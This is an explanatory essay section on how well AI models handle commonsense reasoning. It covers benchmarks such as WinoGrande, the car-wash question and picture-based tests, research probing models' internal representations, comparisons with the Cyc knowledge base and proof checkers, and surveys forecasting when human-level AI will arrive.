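WinoGrande stayed difficult for longer than the original test. GPT-4 scored 87.5% in 2023. Porada (2026), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, reports a 2022 estimate that a model would need two quadrillion weights to reach human accuracy, about 5,000 times as many as the largest open model of 2024. The estimate was extrapolated from DeepMind's Gopher models. Yet Ojastu, Kuulmets and colleagues (2025), in *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, measured 94.7% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has not published that model's size, but it almost certainly has far fewer than two quadrillion weights. The extrapolation assumed that only size would change, but developers also improved the data and the training.

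That score leaves little room to measure further improvement. Ojastu and colleagues found that 89 of the 1,767 test problems were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. A perfect reasoner that could only guess on those would score about 97.5%.

Size still matters for models that have had little training beyond prediction. In October 2026, *Think Twice* reported WinoGrande scores of 61% to 71% for a group of small open models, most with 4 to 12 billion weights. The leading models now need harder tests. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.3% on *BrainBench*, a set of questions that invite a plausible but wrong answer, though it missed most of the questions in some categories.

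### Leaked answers and word associations

High scores on these tests do not prove that a model has used common sense. Researchers found that 37 of the 273 Winograd sentences broke Levesque's rule that word association should not give away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "I have to get it repaired", but "repaired" is associated with roofs rather than trees. A program that solved those 37 by association and guessed the rest would score about 57%, roughly what the first successful system achieved, so this simple kind of association cannot explain a score of 90%.

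Leakage is another possible explanation. The Winograd sentences have been on the web since the early 2010s, so they end up in training data. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of them. A model that remembered all of those and guessed the rest would score about 79%. WinoGrande avoids this problem by keeping its test answers private.

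Gevers and colleagues reworded the public WinoGrande problems so that the blank came at the end. A model that relied on the situation and not the wording should do about as well as before, but every model they tested did worse. The largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, fell from 78% to 70%. They traced little of the drop to memorisation. Some of it may come from the scoring, since they scored the original problems by the probability the model gave to the words after the blank, and the reworded ones by the probability it gave to the answer.

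Rewording can also raise a score. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases in which a model failed the original question but answered a paraphrase correctly, which memorising the original cannot explain. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and reworded questions from several tests, and no model moved more than three places in the ranking. This does not rule out leakage, which could inflate every model's score by a similar amount and leave the ranking unchanged.

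The Estonian study is better evidence that the strongest models' scores don't come mainly from leakage. Ojastu and colleagues had specialists translate the WinoGrande test by hand and adapt it to Estonia, for example by replacing a cactus in the desert with a juniper on an island. No model could have seen this version in training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 93.7%, one percentage point below its English score, and five commercial models averaged 87.8% in Estonian and 88.2% in English. The translators had repaired the flawed problems, though, which made the Estonian version slightly easier. Larger open models lost 5.5 points on average, perhaps because they had seen less Estonian.

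A model's score can also be genuine but reflect only a narrow skill. The writer Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in 2011 that the challenge would produce clever techniques for solving it "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Kocijan and colleagues concluded that he was right and that the test was a poor measure of common sense.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested whether such scores predict performance on other tasks. They ran 23 open models on WinoGrande, three other commonsense tests, and eight further tasks that depend on unstated knowledge. The commonsense scores were good predictors for only two of the eight: working out what a character with a mistaken belief will do, and judging whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. They were poor predictors of how well a model recognises sarcasm or a speaker's feelings. Once Gevers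 and Daelemans controlled for each model's size, family and general ability, none of the links was statistically reliable. With only 23 models, all older than the best of 2026, and as few as 31 questions in one task, the study could easily have missed real links. But the results suggest that "common sense" covers several abilities that a model can have separately, as Davis's separate theories of time, space and minds would lead one to expect.

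### What is inside the models

Another approach is to examine what happens inside a model as it processes a sentence. At each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, often several thousand, that it uses to make its prediction. Researchers look for information in this list with a probe, a simple formula that they fit to some examples and then test on new ones. If h is the list of numbers for an object in a sentence, a linear probe for its position has the form

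position = W × h

where W is a table of fixed numbers with three rows, one for each dimension of space. The same W has to work for every object. If it does, the model's numbers are arranged in a way that reflects where things are.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a set of directions within language models' internal numbers that corresponds to the positions of objects in three-dimensional space. The models learned this arrangement without anyone specifying coordinates. Other researchers have found similar linear patterns for real places and dates.

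A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the model's internal numbers and see how its output changes. The best-known case involves Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. A small model learned only from lists of moves, with no description of the board, yet its internal numbers represented which discs were where. When researchers edited those numbers to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. This shows that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of a situation that the model then uses. However, Othello has exact rules and a small board, so the result does not establish that a model tracks what is happening in a kitchen or a conversation as reliably.

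*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews this evidence and similar results for chess, and points out that it is hard to tell which statistical features of such complex tasks produce the representations. So researchers cannot yet predict which parts of the everyday world a model will represent well.

These findings bear on McDermott's complaint about arbitrary symbols, and on the reply that enough linked statements would leave only one sensible interpretation. A language model's tokens are as arbitrary as G1757, yet training recovered something of the layout of space from the relations between them alone. Colour is less settled. Liu and colleagues noted that a model could match every object to its colour without representing that scarlet is a kind of red.

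The same model can have both real understanding and surface associations, so the evidence does not support choosing between them. For example, a model with a usable representation of space can still give different answers when someone rewords a question.

### Learning from video and movement

Video contains much of what people never put into words, and developers can train models on it in the same way. A model learns by reconstructing or predicting images, so it does better if it has captured how water pours or cups fall. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Google DeepMind's Veo 3, which generates video from a description, could simulate buoyancy and solve mazes without being trained on those tasks, in tests covering more than 18,000 of its videos. A convincing video of a floating cork is weaker evidence of physical knowledge than a correct prediction about a real cork,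 since a model can learn what floating looks like without learning which objects float. Even so, these videos involve the kind of physical knowledge that Morgenstern and Shanahan needed dozens of pages to write down for a single egg.

Robots can learn from recordings that pair camera images with how a human operator moved the robot's arm. A model trained on these recordings predicts the next movement instead of the next word. This gives it a way to learn how hard to tap an egg, which the cook could not explain.

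### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, turned such successes into a general argument against hand-coding. He wrote that general methods that can use more computing power win in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, computing power is more or less fixed, so the quickest way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. Over a longer period, much more computing power becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that depend on what people put in. In chess, many researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, and Sutton recalled their dismay in 1997 when a program based on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

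Cyc fits this pattern well. Its staff added only about twice as many assertions per person-year after 2002 as in its first decade. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same money buys about a million times as much computing after forty years (2^20 ≈ 1,050,000). A method limited by human labour could hardly keep up, even if every assertion was correct.

Sutton's argument generalises from past cases, and it can make learning sound more independent of people than it is. Kasparov's opponent, IBM's Deep Blue, also relied on rules for judging positions, which its builders had refined with help from grandmasters. People choose the text a language model learns from, design the network and decide what counts as a good answer. After training a model to predict text, developers usually train it further on worked examples and human ratings of its answers.

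The instructions given to caption writers affect what their captions mention. Kamath and colleagues had people describe the same 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from a standard collection, 2% of the captions mentioned something absent from the picture and 2% mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the figures rose to 52% and 44%. Longer captions alone did not have this effect. GPT-4's captions also had gaps, because it had learned from people who leave the same things out.

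Better-chosen data also improved the models. Molmo, a model whose annotators had to mention positions and counts, scored up to 87.6% on the questions about left, right, on and under that models trained on web captions had done badly on. In a small experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained another model, LLaVA-1.5, on 26,000 extra examples. When 39% of these involved counting, its score on a counting test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. With the same number of ordinary examples, it rose only to 50.7%.

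This work is very different from writing assertions in Cyc. An annotator who writes that the cat is to the left of the dog does not have to define "left", list the exceptions or choose a microtheory. Developers still have to notice what is missing from their data, as Lenat's staff had to notice what was missing from Cyc, but they can collect more examples and let the model learn the general rule.

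## What do learned systems still get wrong, and would written knowledge fix it?

The strongest language models of late 2026 seldom fail written questions about everyday life, but they still misjudge pictures and videos that people understand at a glance. Adding written facts would probably fix few of these mistakes. In the cases researchers have examined closely, the model usually either misread the scene or had the relevant fact and failed to apply it.

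### The car wash question

In February 2026 a question spread on social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? They should drive, because the car has to be there. Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 models once each, and 42 recommended walking (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 2026). It then asked each model ten times, and only five were right every time. About 10,000 people also chose between the same two answers, and only 71.5% chose driving.

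Answering "drive" is not good evidence of common sense either, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *The Model Says Walk*. A model might have learned only that driving is the safe answer to such questions. To find out, you have to change the errand to one where the person should walk, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of situations that differ by a few words at most. In one version a hidden requirement applies, and in the other it doesn't. In one pair, for example, they changed a couch to a lamp, which a person can carry. They then calculated each model's selectivity:

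S = p(demanding option | requirement applies) − p(demanding option | it does not)

The demanding option, such as driving, is the one that meets the requirement. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always recommends driving scores 0. The table shows scores for the human raters and four of the ten models.

| | Requirement applies | It does not | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
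| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it chose the demanding option 18% of the time when there was no need. All ten models chose the demanding option needlessly more often than they missed a requirement. The human score is somewhat inflated because the ratings behind it were also used to select the test pairs.

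A further experiment shows what goes wrong. Li and colleagues took seven models whose probabilities they could read directly, and varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop. At each distance d they calculated a score:

s(d) = ln( p(walk) / p(drive) )

The car wash curve had nearly the same shape as the coffee shop curve, but was lower by a roughly constant amount, between 2 and 10 depending on the model. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its score for the car wash would stay below zero at every distance. In six of the seven models, the drop was too small to outweigh the preference for walking short distances, and they switched to driving only when the car wash was somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres away. These models had learned that washing a car favours driving, but they weighed this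 against the distance, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed there.

Among the failures of 2026, this one is the best case for written rules. Cyc could include the rule that a thing must be at a car wash to be washed there. That rule would exclude walking to wash a car, whether the car wash was 50 metres or 5 kilometres away, and would not affect the trip to buy a gift card.

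### The model often has the fact already

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of the same weakness. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for help with an impossible plan, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and includes numbers that invite a calculation. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in only 54.8% of the questions. More numbers made the models more likely to fail. Wu and colleagues had kept the questions that made a strong model fail, so their results do not show how often models fail this way in ordinary use.

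Some models identified the trap but complied anyway. GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, did this on 44% of the questions and avoided the trap on only 27%. When Wu and colleagues removed the distracting task and asked about the underlying fact, models that had failed in this way could often state it. In those cases, a knowledge base would have supplied a fact the models could already state.

A small experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared added facts with added structure. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked it the car wash question 20 times under each of six sets of instructions:

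| Instructions | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A role for the model to play | 0% |
| Facts about the user, including the car's model and where it was parked | 30% |
| Set out the situation, task, action and result before answering | 85% |
| Those facts and that structure | 95% |
| Everything together | 100% |

The facts helped, but much less than making the model state the goal first. The gap between 30% and 85% is 11 answers out of 20, too many to attribute to chance, whereas the gap between 85% and 95% is only two. Jo's facts described one particular car and did not include the general rule that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, so this is only an indirect test of the kind of knowledge Cyc holds.

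More text can also make a model's answers worse. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, a follow-up from March 2026, tested the same structure with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its own, the structure produced the right answer in all 100 trials of a verification run. When it was only one part of the long instructions that a commercial product might use, the model got 0% right with one set of instructions and 30% with another. Adding thousands of written facts to a model's instructions is likely to cause similar trouble, a new form of the old problem of relevance.

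Neither experiment included a version of the question in which walking was right, so neither could rule out that the model had only become more cautious. Li and colleagues found that some apparent fixes have only this effect. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on questions where a requirement always applied, but slightly lowered its selectivity. Of the twelve comparisons they planned in advance, testing three prompts on four models, only one showed an improvement.

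Written statements helped the small model that West and colleagues trained in 2021, but that model had far more to gain from extra facts than a leading model of 2026 does.

### Newer models and harder tests

The models in these experiments date from the first half of 2026 or earlier. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about space, time and social situations, covers a longer period. It has 213 questions with six options each, and each model answers all of them five times, according to *SimpleBench*, a guide to the test by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7% in SimpleBench's early results. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 76.4% in late 2025, and Claude Fable 5.1 had 86.6% by September 2026, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

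The human average is 83.7%, from nine people who answered 25 questions each. With only 225 answers, the margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.837 × 0.163 / 225) ≈ 0.048

or nearly five percentage points in either direction, even before allowing for differences between people. The best models are therefore about level with people on this test, and nobody can tell from it which are better.

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of 136 problems that most people find easy. Each problem has four versions with different names or layouts, making 544 questions. Four people tried one version of each problem without tools and got 90.8% right, typically taking about a minute per problem. The researchers had already removed problems that fewer than three of the four could solve, so this figure overstates how well people would do on the original collection. They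 had also kept only questions that at least one model of mid-2026 got wrong.

GPT-6.2 Astra still got 97.8% right. The researchers also calculated that it would answer all four versions of a problem correctly, on four attempts each, for 92.4% of the problems. If its errors were spread randomly across those 16 answers, the figure would be about 0.978^16, or 70%. Its mistakes are instead concentrated in a few questions that it gets wrong almost every time. Claude Fable 5.2 was less dependable, with 93.4% of single answers right but only 73.7% of problems right on all 16 attempts.

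Most of the errors had little to do with missing facts. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, for example by miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed. Another 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question and overlooking a changed detail, such as by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. People showed the opposite pattern, with their highest accuracy on pictures and their lowest on logic and calculation. Only four of the 136 problems directly test physical common sense, though, so a high overall score is weak evidence of that ability.

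### Pictures, robots and roads

People still do far better than learned systems when the answer depends on what a scene implies. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested both with 522 questions about pictures and silent video clips, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Three reviewers had to approve every question, and the team rejected any that required expert knowledge or could be answered by zooming in on the picture. Twenty people scored 93.1%. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6%, and 6.6% without the pictures.

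Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), from one of the two companies that built the test, gives examples. One picture shows a striped flag, and the question is which way the wind is blowing. The answer is towards the camera, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "from right to left" on three attempts each. Another picture shows crew preparing an aircraft to fly, with its access panels open. All three models took the crew for visitors.

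Cyc could easily include the fact that flags stream away from the wind, but language models have surely learned that too. The models got the flag wrong because they misidentified the direction it pointed. Written knowledge was more likely to help with the aircraft, where a rule connecting open panels with maintenance might have helped if the model had detected the panels.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 failures by cause. Misreading something visible accounted for 53%, failing to infer something unseen for 41%, and faulty reasoning for 5%. In about half of the inference failures, the model missed the decisive visual clue. A lack of general knowledge could plausibly be the main problem in the remaining cases, roughly a quarter of all failures. The true share may be lower, because someone who knows a great deal about engines can still misjudge what is hidden behind one.

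Guo and colleagues found that letting models inspect the pictures again with software tools helped more than letting them think longer. With the tools, Claude Opus 5's score on 388 of the tasks rose from 30.8% to 51.3%. The best combination, with GPT-6 Astra, reached 59.3%. Errors about depth hardly changed, because enlarging a flat photograph adds no information about depth.

The gap may already be narrower. Guo and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra, which reliably solved 90.2% of the picture problems in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared with 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

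Mistakes matter more when a machine has to act. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated robot in ten tasks. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. The same month, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Fortune* also reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A machine can evidently be safer than people on average and still fail in a rare situation that most drivers would understand. A written rule against entering closed roads would help only if the car recognised the closure.

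### Joining Cyc to a language model

In 2023, Lenat and Marcus thought that language models and systems like Cyc should work together. They listed 16 abilities that a trustworthy general AI would need. It should keep track of its sources, retract answers that turn out to be wrong, and answer a series of "why?" questions until it reaches basic facts. It should also make the deductions that people make, and recognize the limits of its knowledge well enough to label its guesses. The list also includes analogy, an understanding of people's beliefs, and ethical principles that users can inspect.

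They gave examples of what language models lacked at the time. ChatGPT told them that Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, but when they asked whether he dies during the play, it said there was no way to know. It also gave a doctor who asked for a reference a convincing citation to an article that did not exist.

They proposed a combination in which Cyc would check a language model's statements, reject false ones and give reasons for the rest. The language model would suggest new assertions for Cyc. The check would work well in the Romeo example, because a single rule, that anyone who commits suicide dies, contradicts the second answer.

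Other statements are harder to check. A person or program has to translate them accurately into CycL, and Cyc must hold the relevant knowledge. The checker must also be more reliable than the model it checks, which becomes harder as models improve. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 are wrong. A checker that catches 80% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of right ones would catch 16 errors and reject 49 correct answers, so about three-quarters of the answers it rejected would be correct. If a weaker model made 400 errors, the same checker would catch 320 and reject only 30 correct answers.

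The demand for explanations is more justified than the complaint about simple mistakes. A hospital cannot learn from a model's 97.8% score on easy questions why the model recommended a treatment or which source it relied on. It is less clear whether Cyc could explain a language model's conclusion, because Cyc would give its own reasons for the answer, and the model may have reached it in another way.

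### Proof checkers

Mathematics is where explicit logic has most plainly helped learned systems. Lean is a formal language with a program that checks proofs. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a person or a model writes the numbers as 2a and 2b, and then shows that

2a + 2b = 2(a + b)

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and definitions. It almost never accepts a faulty one, so a language model can try thousands of bad proofs and keep the one that passes. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Xena Project, which promotes the use of Lean, reported that about 45% of them came with code for a computer to check.

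Lean can check a proof without everyday knowledge, such as the fact that cups fall, because a mathematical statement and the definitions mathematicians have agreed on contain everything that bears on whether the statement is true. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what its author intended.

Lean could also check the reasoning in the car wash problem. Given the premises that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there, that it is now at home, and that it stays at home if its owner walks, Lean could confirm that walking will not get it washed. But those premises are the common sense, and Lean cannot check whether they are true or whether one is missing. If the car is already at the car wash, the second premise is false and the proof is useless, even though it is valid. Success in mathematics therefore supports using logic to check reasoning, but it doesn't settle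 whether anyone should write down millions of everyday facts.

### A new knowledge resource

More than 50 researchers met at an AI conference in 2025 to discuss what a successor to Cyc should look like. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) sets out the resulting proposal. Its signatories include Lifschitz and Morgenstern, who had formalised egg cracking, and Witbrock, who had worked on Cyc.

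The proposed collection of knowledge modules would be open, and engineers could install the modules as easily as a software library. Each piece of knowledge would come with its source and the context in which it holds. The language would have to be more expressive than a knowledge graph, and Lean is one candidate. Contributors would follow shared conventions and spend less time arguing about the ideal representation. The proposal is partly a response to Cyc, whose owners kept most of it private.

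Chaudhri and colleagues make their strongest case for written knowledge in fields that already have exact rules, such as income tax, where mistakes are costly and the taxpayer may want to see the calculation. They also expect robots to benefit from a shared store of everyday knowledge, because engineers now build such knowledge separately for each project. That would save work, but the picture tests suggest that a robot would still often misjudge the scene in front of it.

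In their proposal, Chaudhri and colleagues treat Lenat's 1995 question, whether something simpler than Cyc would do, as still unsettled. They acknowledge that neural networks and knowledge graphs have since made great progress on many of the jobs Lenat had in mind, such as translation and correcting spelling. That progress nearly answers the question for those jobs. For others, they sensibly suggest adding the knowledge to a working system and measuring whether it performs better. They also want to see whether people who didn't create the knowledge adopt it, which largely didn't happen with Cyc.

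In one survey, 61.8% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. It is unclear what "half of the techniques" means in practice, and a symbolic technique need not involve a large store of written facts.

### AlexNot

AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network, shows how far symbolic methods can get without such a store. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* and tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

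AlexNot searches for a program that turns every "before" grid into its "after" grid. It varies promising candidates and favors those that account for the examples most accurately with the least code. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on a few basic ideas, such as movement and counting, guide the search, and people can read every rule it finds. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, at a cost of 3.5 cents per thousand puzzles.

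That is impressive for the price, but learned systems score far higher. TAAFT's *AI benchmarks* lists GPT-5.5 at 85% on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the next test in the series, which uses interactive games. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with the leading neural program from the 2025 contest. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, which Case and Danger report is better than either program alone. They do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

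AlexNot is more like Eurisko than Cyc because it solves puzzles by searching with a few general ideas. Each puzzle has a different rule, so nobody could have written down the answers in advance, and thirty million assertions about everyday things and historical figures would not have helped.

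## Do forecasts support a date of 2100?

Forecasts give little support to 2100 as the most likely date for human-level machine intelligence. Dates that late came mainly from people who extrapolated the slow progress of earlier decades, or from one survey question about automating every job. Excluding that question, most forecasts since 2023 give at least even odds of human-level machine intelligence before 2060. By November 2026, one group gave roughly even odds that machines would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Several careful forecasts still give about a one-in-five chance that human-level machine intelligence will not arrive by 2100.

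### Extrapolating from past progress

Robin Hanson, the economist who had defended Cyc in 2008, asked people who had spent 20 years in an AI subfield how much of the distance to human ability it had covered in that time, instead of asking when human-level AI would arrive. In *AI Progress Estimate*, his own answer for the parts of AI that deal with probability was 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years he saw a slowdown, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. Most of the researchers he questioned from 2012 onwards put their own subfields below 10%. According to AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, only one of them had seen progress speed up, and that person worked in the slowest subfield.

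The rest is division:

total years = 20 / share of the distance covered

If the past 20 years covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years at the same pace, leaving 180 to 380 years to go. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson concluded that half of the subfields would need two to four centuries. He thought a broadly capable machine would probably take even longer, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields.

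AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* spells out the assumptions that AI keeps progressing at the average rate seen so far and reaches human level when the median subfield does. The resulting date depends heavily on the assumed rate. A subfield that covered 5% of the distance to human level between 1992 and 2012 would get there in 2392 at a constant rate. If it instead covered twice as much in each 20-year period as in the one before, it would reach 15% by 2032, 35% by 2052 and 75% by 2072, and would finish in about 2078.

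Larger surveys did find acceleration. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked AI researchers similar questions in 2016, and the same kind of calculation on their answers gave 36 years instead of several centuries. The answers from 2023 gave 19 years. In that year's survey, 60% of researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

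AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* considers why Hanson's method gave later dates than other surveys. His sample was small and may have included unusually slow subfields. He also asked his questions in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own views. Researchers may also be too optimistic when asked directly for a date, but that cannot explain the figure of 19 years, because it also came from questions about past progress.

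A deeper weakness of Hanson's method is that it assumes each subfield will continue at its own pace. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell estimated that work on analogy had covered 5% of the distance in 20 years. Her program Copycat was designed specifically for puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" Language models later learned to answer ordinary puzzles of this kind without being designed for them, and the same training enabled them to translate, summarise and write code. Once one method had replaced many, the old pace of each subfield was a poor guide to its future. A forecast that depends on a single method can also be too early, as Lenat's dates for Cyc were.

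### Counting the years of failure

Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy wanted to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive without depending on any view about how AI works. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he used little more than the fact that researchers had been trying to build it since 1956 without success. AGI is a common name for human-level AI, but it has many competing definitions. Davidson meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

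The model treats each year as one attempt with the same unknown chance of success. A forecaster chooses p₁, the chance that the field would have succeeded in its first year, and lowers the estimate after every failure. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next year after n failed years is

1 / (1/p₁ + n)

Multiplying the chances of failure for the next m years gives

P(no AGI in m years) = (1/p₁ + n − 1) / (1/p₁ + n + m − 1)

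Davidson's central choice for p₁ was 1 in 300. By the end of 2020 the field had failed for 65 years, and 80 remained until the end of 2100. The chance of continued failure is therefore

(300 + 65 − 1) / (300 + 65 + 80 − 1) = 364/444 ≈ 0.82

which leaves an 18% chance of AGI by 2100. With p₁ at 1 in 100 the chance is 33%, and with p₁ at 1 in 1,000 it is 7%.

Davidson also tried versions that counted a certain amount of research work or computing, instead of a year, as one attempt. Both had been growing quickly, so these versions included more attempts in the coming decades. His central estimates were about 8% by 2036 (range 1–18%, from the full report) and about 20% by 2100 (range 5–35%).

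This was a sensible starting point for someone who knew nothing about the current state of AI, but it is a poor final estimate because it counts every year without AGI as the same kind of failure. Repeating the simple calculation at the end of 2025, after 70 failed years, gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2100 (1 − 369/444). The estimate falls by a percentage point over five years, even though language models went from writing short passages to doing long programming tasks in that time.

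### What AI researchers predicted

Researchers have answered surveys about the date for more than fifty years. In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when machines would show intelligence at adult human level. Almost all expected it to take at least 20 years, and they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50. The median answer was therefore 50 years, or about 2022.

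Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013, including highly cited AI researchers and people at two AI-related conferences. About 170 people replied, a little under a third of those invited. Müller and Bostrom published the results as *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, which they posted online again in 2025.

AI Impacts ran the largest surveys. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and compare them with those from 2016. They invited people who had recently published at leading AI conferences, and asked about "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labor" in separate questions.

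| Survey | People who took part | What machines must be able to do | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Show intelligence at adult human level | About 2022 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | About 170 | Most jobs, at least as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2060 |
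| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | The same | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | The same | 2116 |

In 2023, researchers thought machines would be able to do every task 69 years before they could do every occupation. This is odd, because an occupation consists of tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just imagined a machine performing surgery has more specific obstacles in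 mind than someone asked only about "every task".

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that people may have imagined humans keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood. Both questions told people to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, but some may not have followed this instruction.

The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half of the researchers gave the years by which the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance for fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the 2023 survey, the first group's forecasts reached even odds for "every task" in 2040, and the second group's in 2057. This 17-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view.

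People who use a survey's results can misread its questions, just as respondents can. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked members of a panel it runs what share of them would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the answers are not the probability of rapid progress. Someone certain that 40% of members would choose "rapid" should answer 40%, even though they would also be certain that most members would choose something else.

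Both AI Impacts questions require more than human-level machine intelligence. They include physical work, and they require machines to be better and cheaper than people, not merely as good. Their dates should therefore be later than those for machines that match people at cognitive tasks. The date of 2116 is the best survey evidence for an arrival after 2100, but it is a forecast of something harder to achieve than human-level machine intelligence.

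### A median date and the chance by 2100

A median of 2050 means even odds by 2050, but the chance by 2100 could be 60% or 99%, so a forecast for 2100 needs a separate figure. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) provides one from an April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting short-term political and economic events).

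The question was whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Among those who assumed it would happen, the median date was 2050.

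That date leaves out the 20% chance that it will not happen this century. Combining the two medians gives a rough correction:

- by 2039, 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050, 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065, 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The chance therefore reaches 50% in about 2058 rather than 2050. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, and their median date if it happens was slightly earlier, at 2047.

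Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with an excellent short-term record, gave similar odds three years earlier. Its members made their forecasts on 21 January 2023, though the figures sometimes appear with the date January 2026. Samotsvety (2023) defined AGI as a system that could pass for a well-informed human when questioned by judges trying to expose it. The eight forecasters' average probability of AGI was 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their average date was 2041 for a 50% chance and 2164 for a 90% chance.

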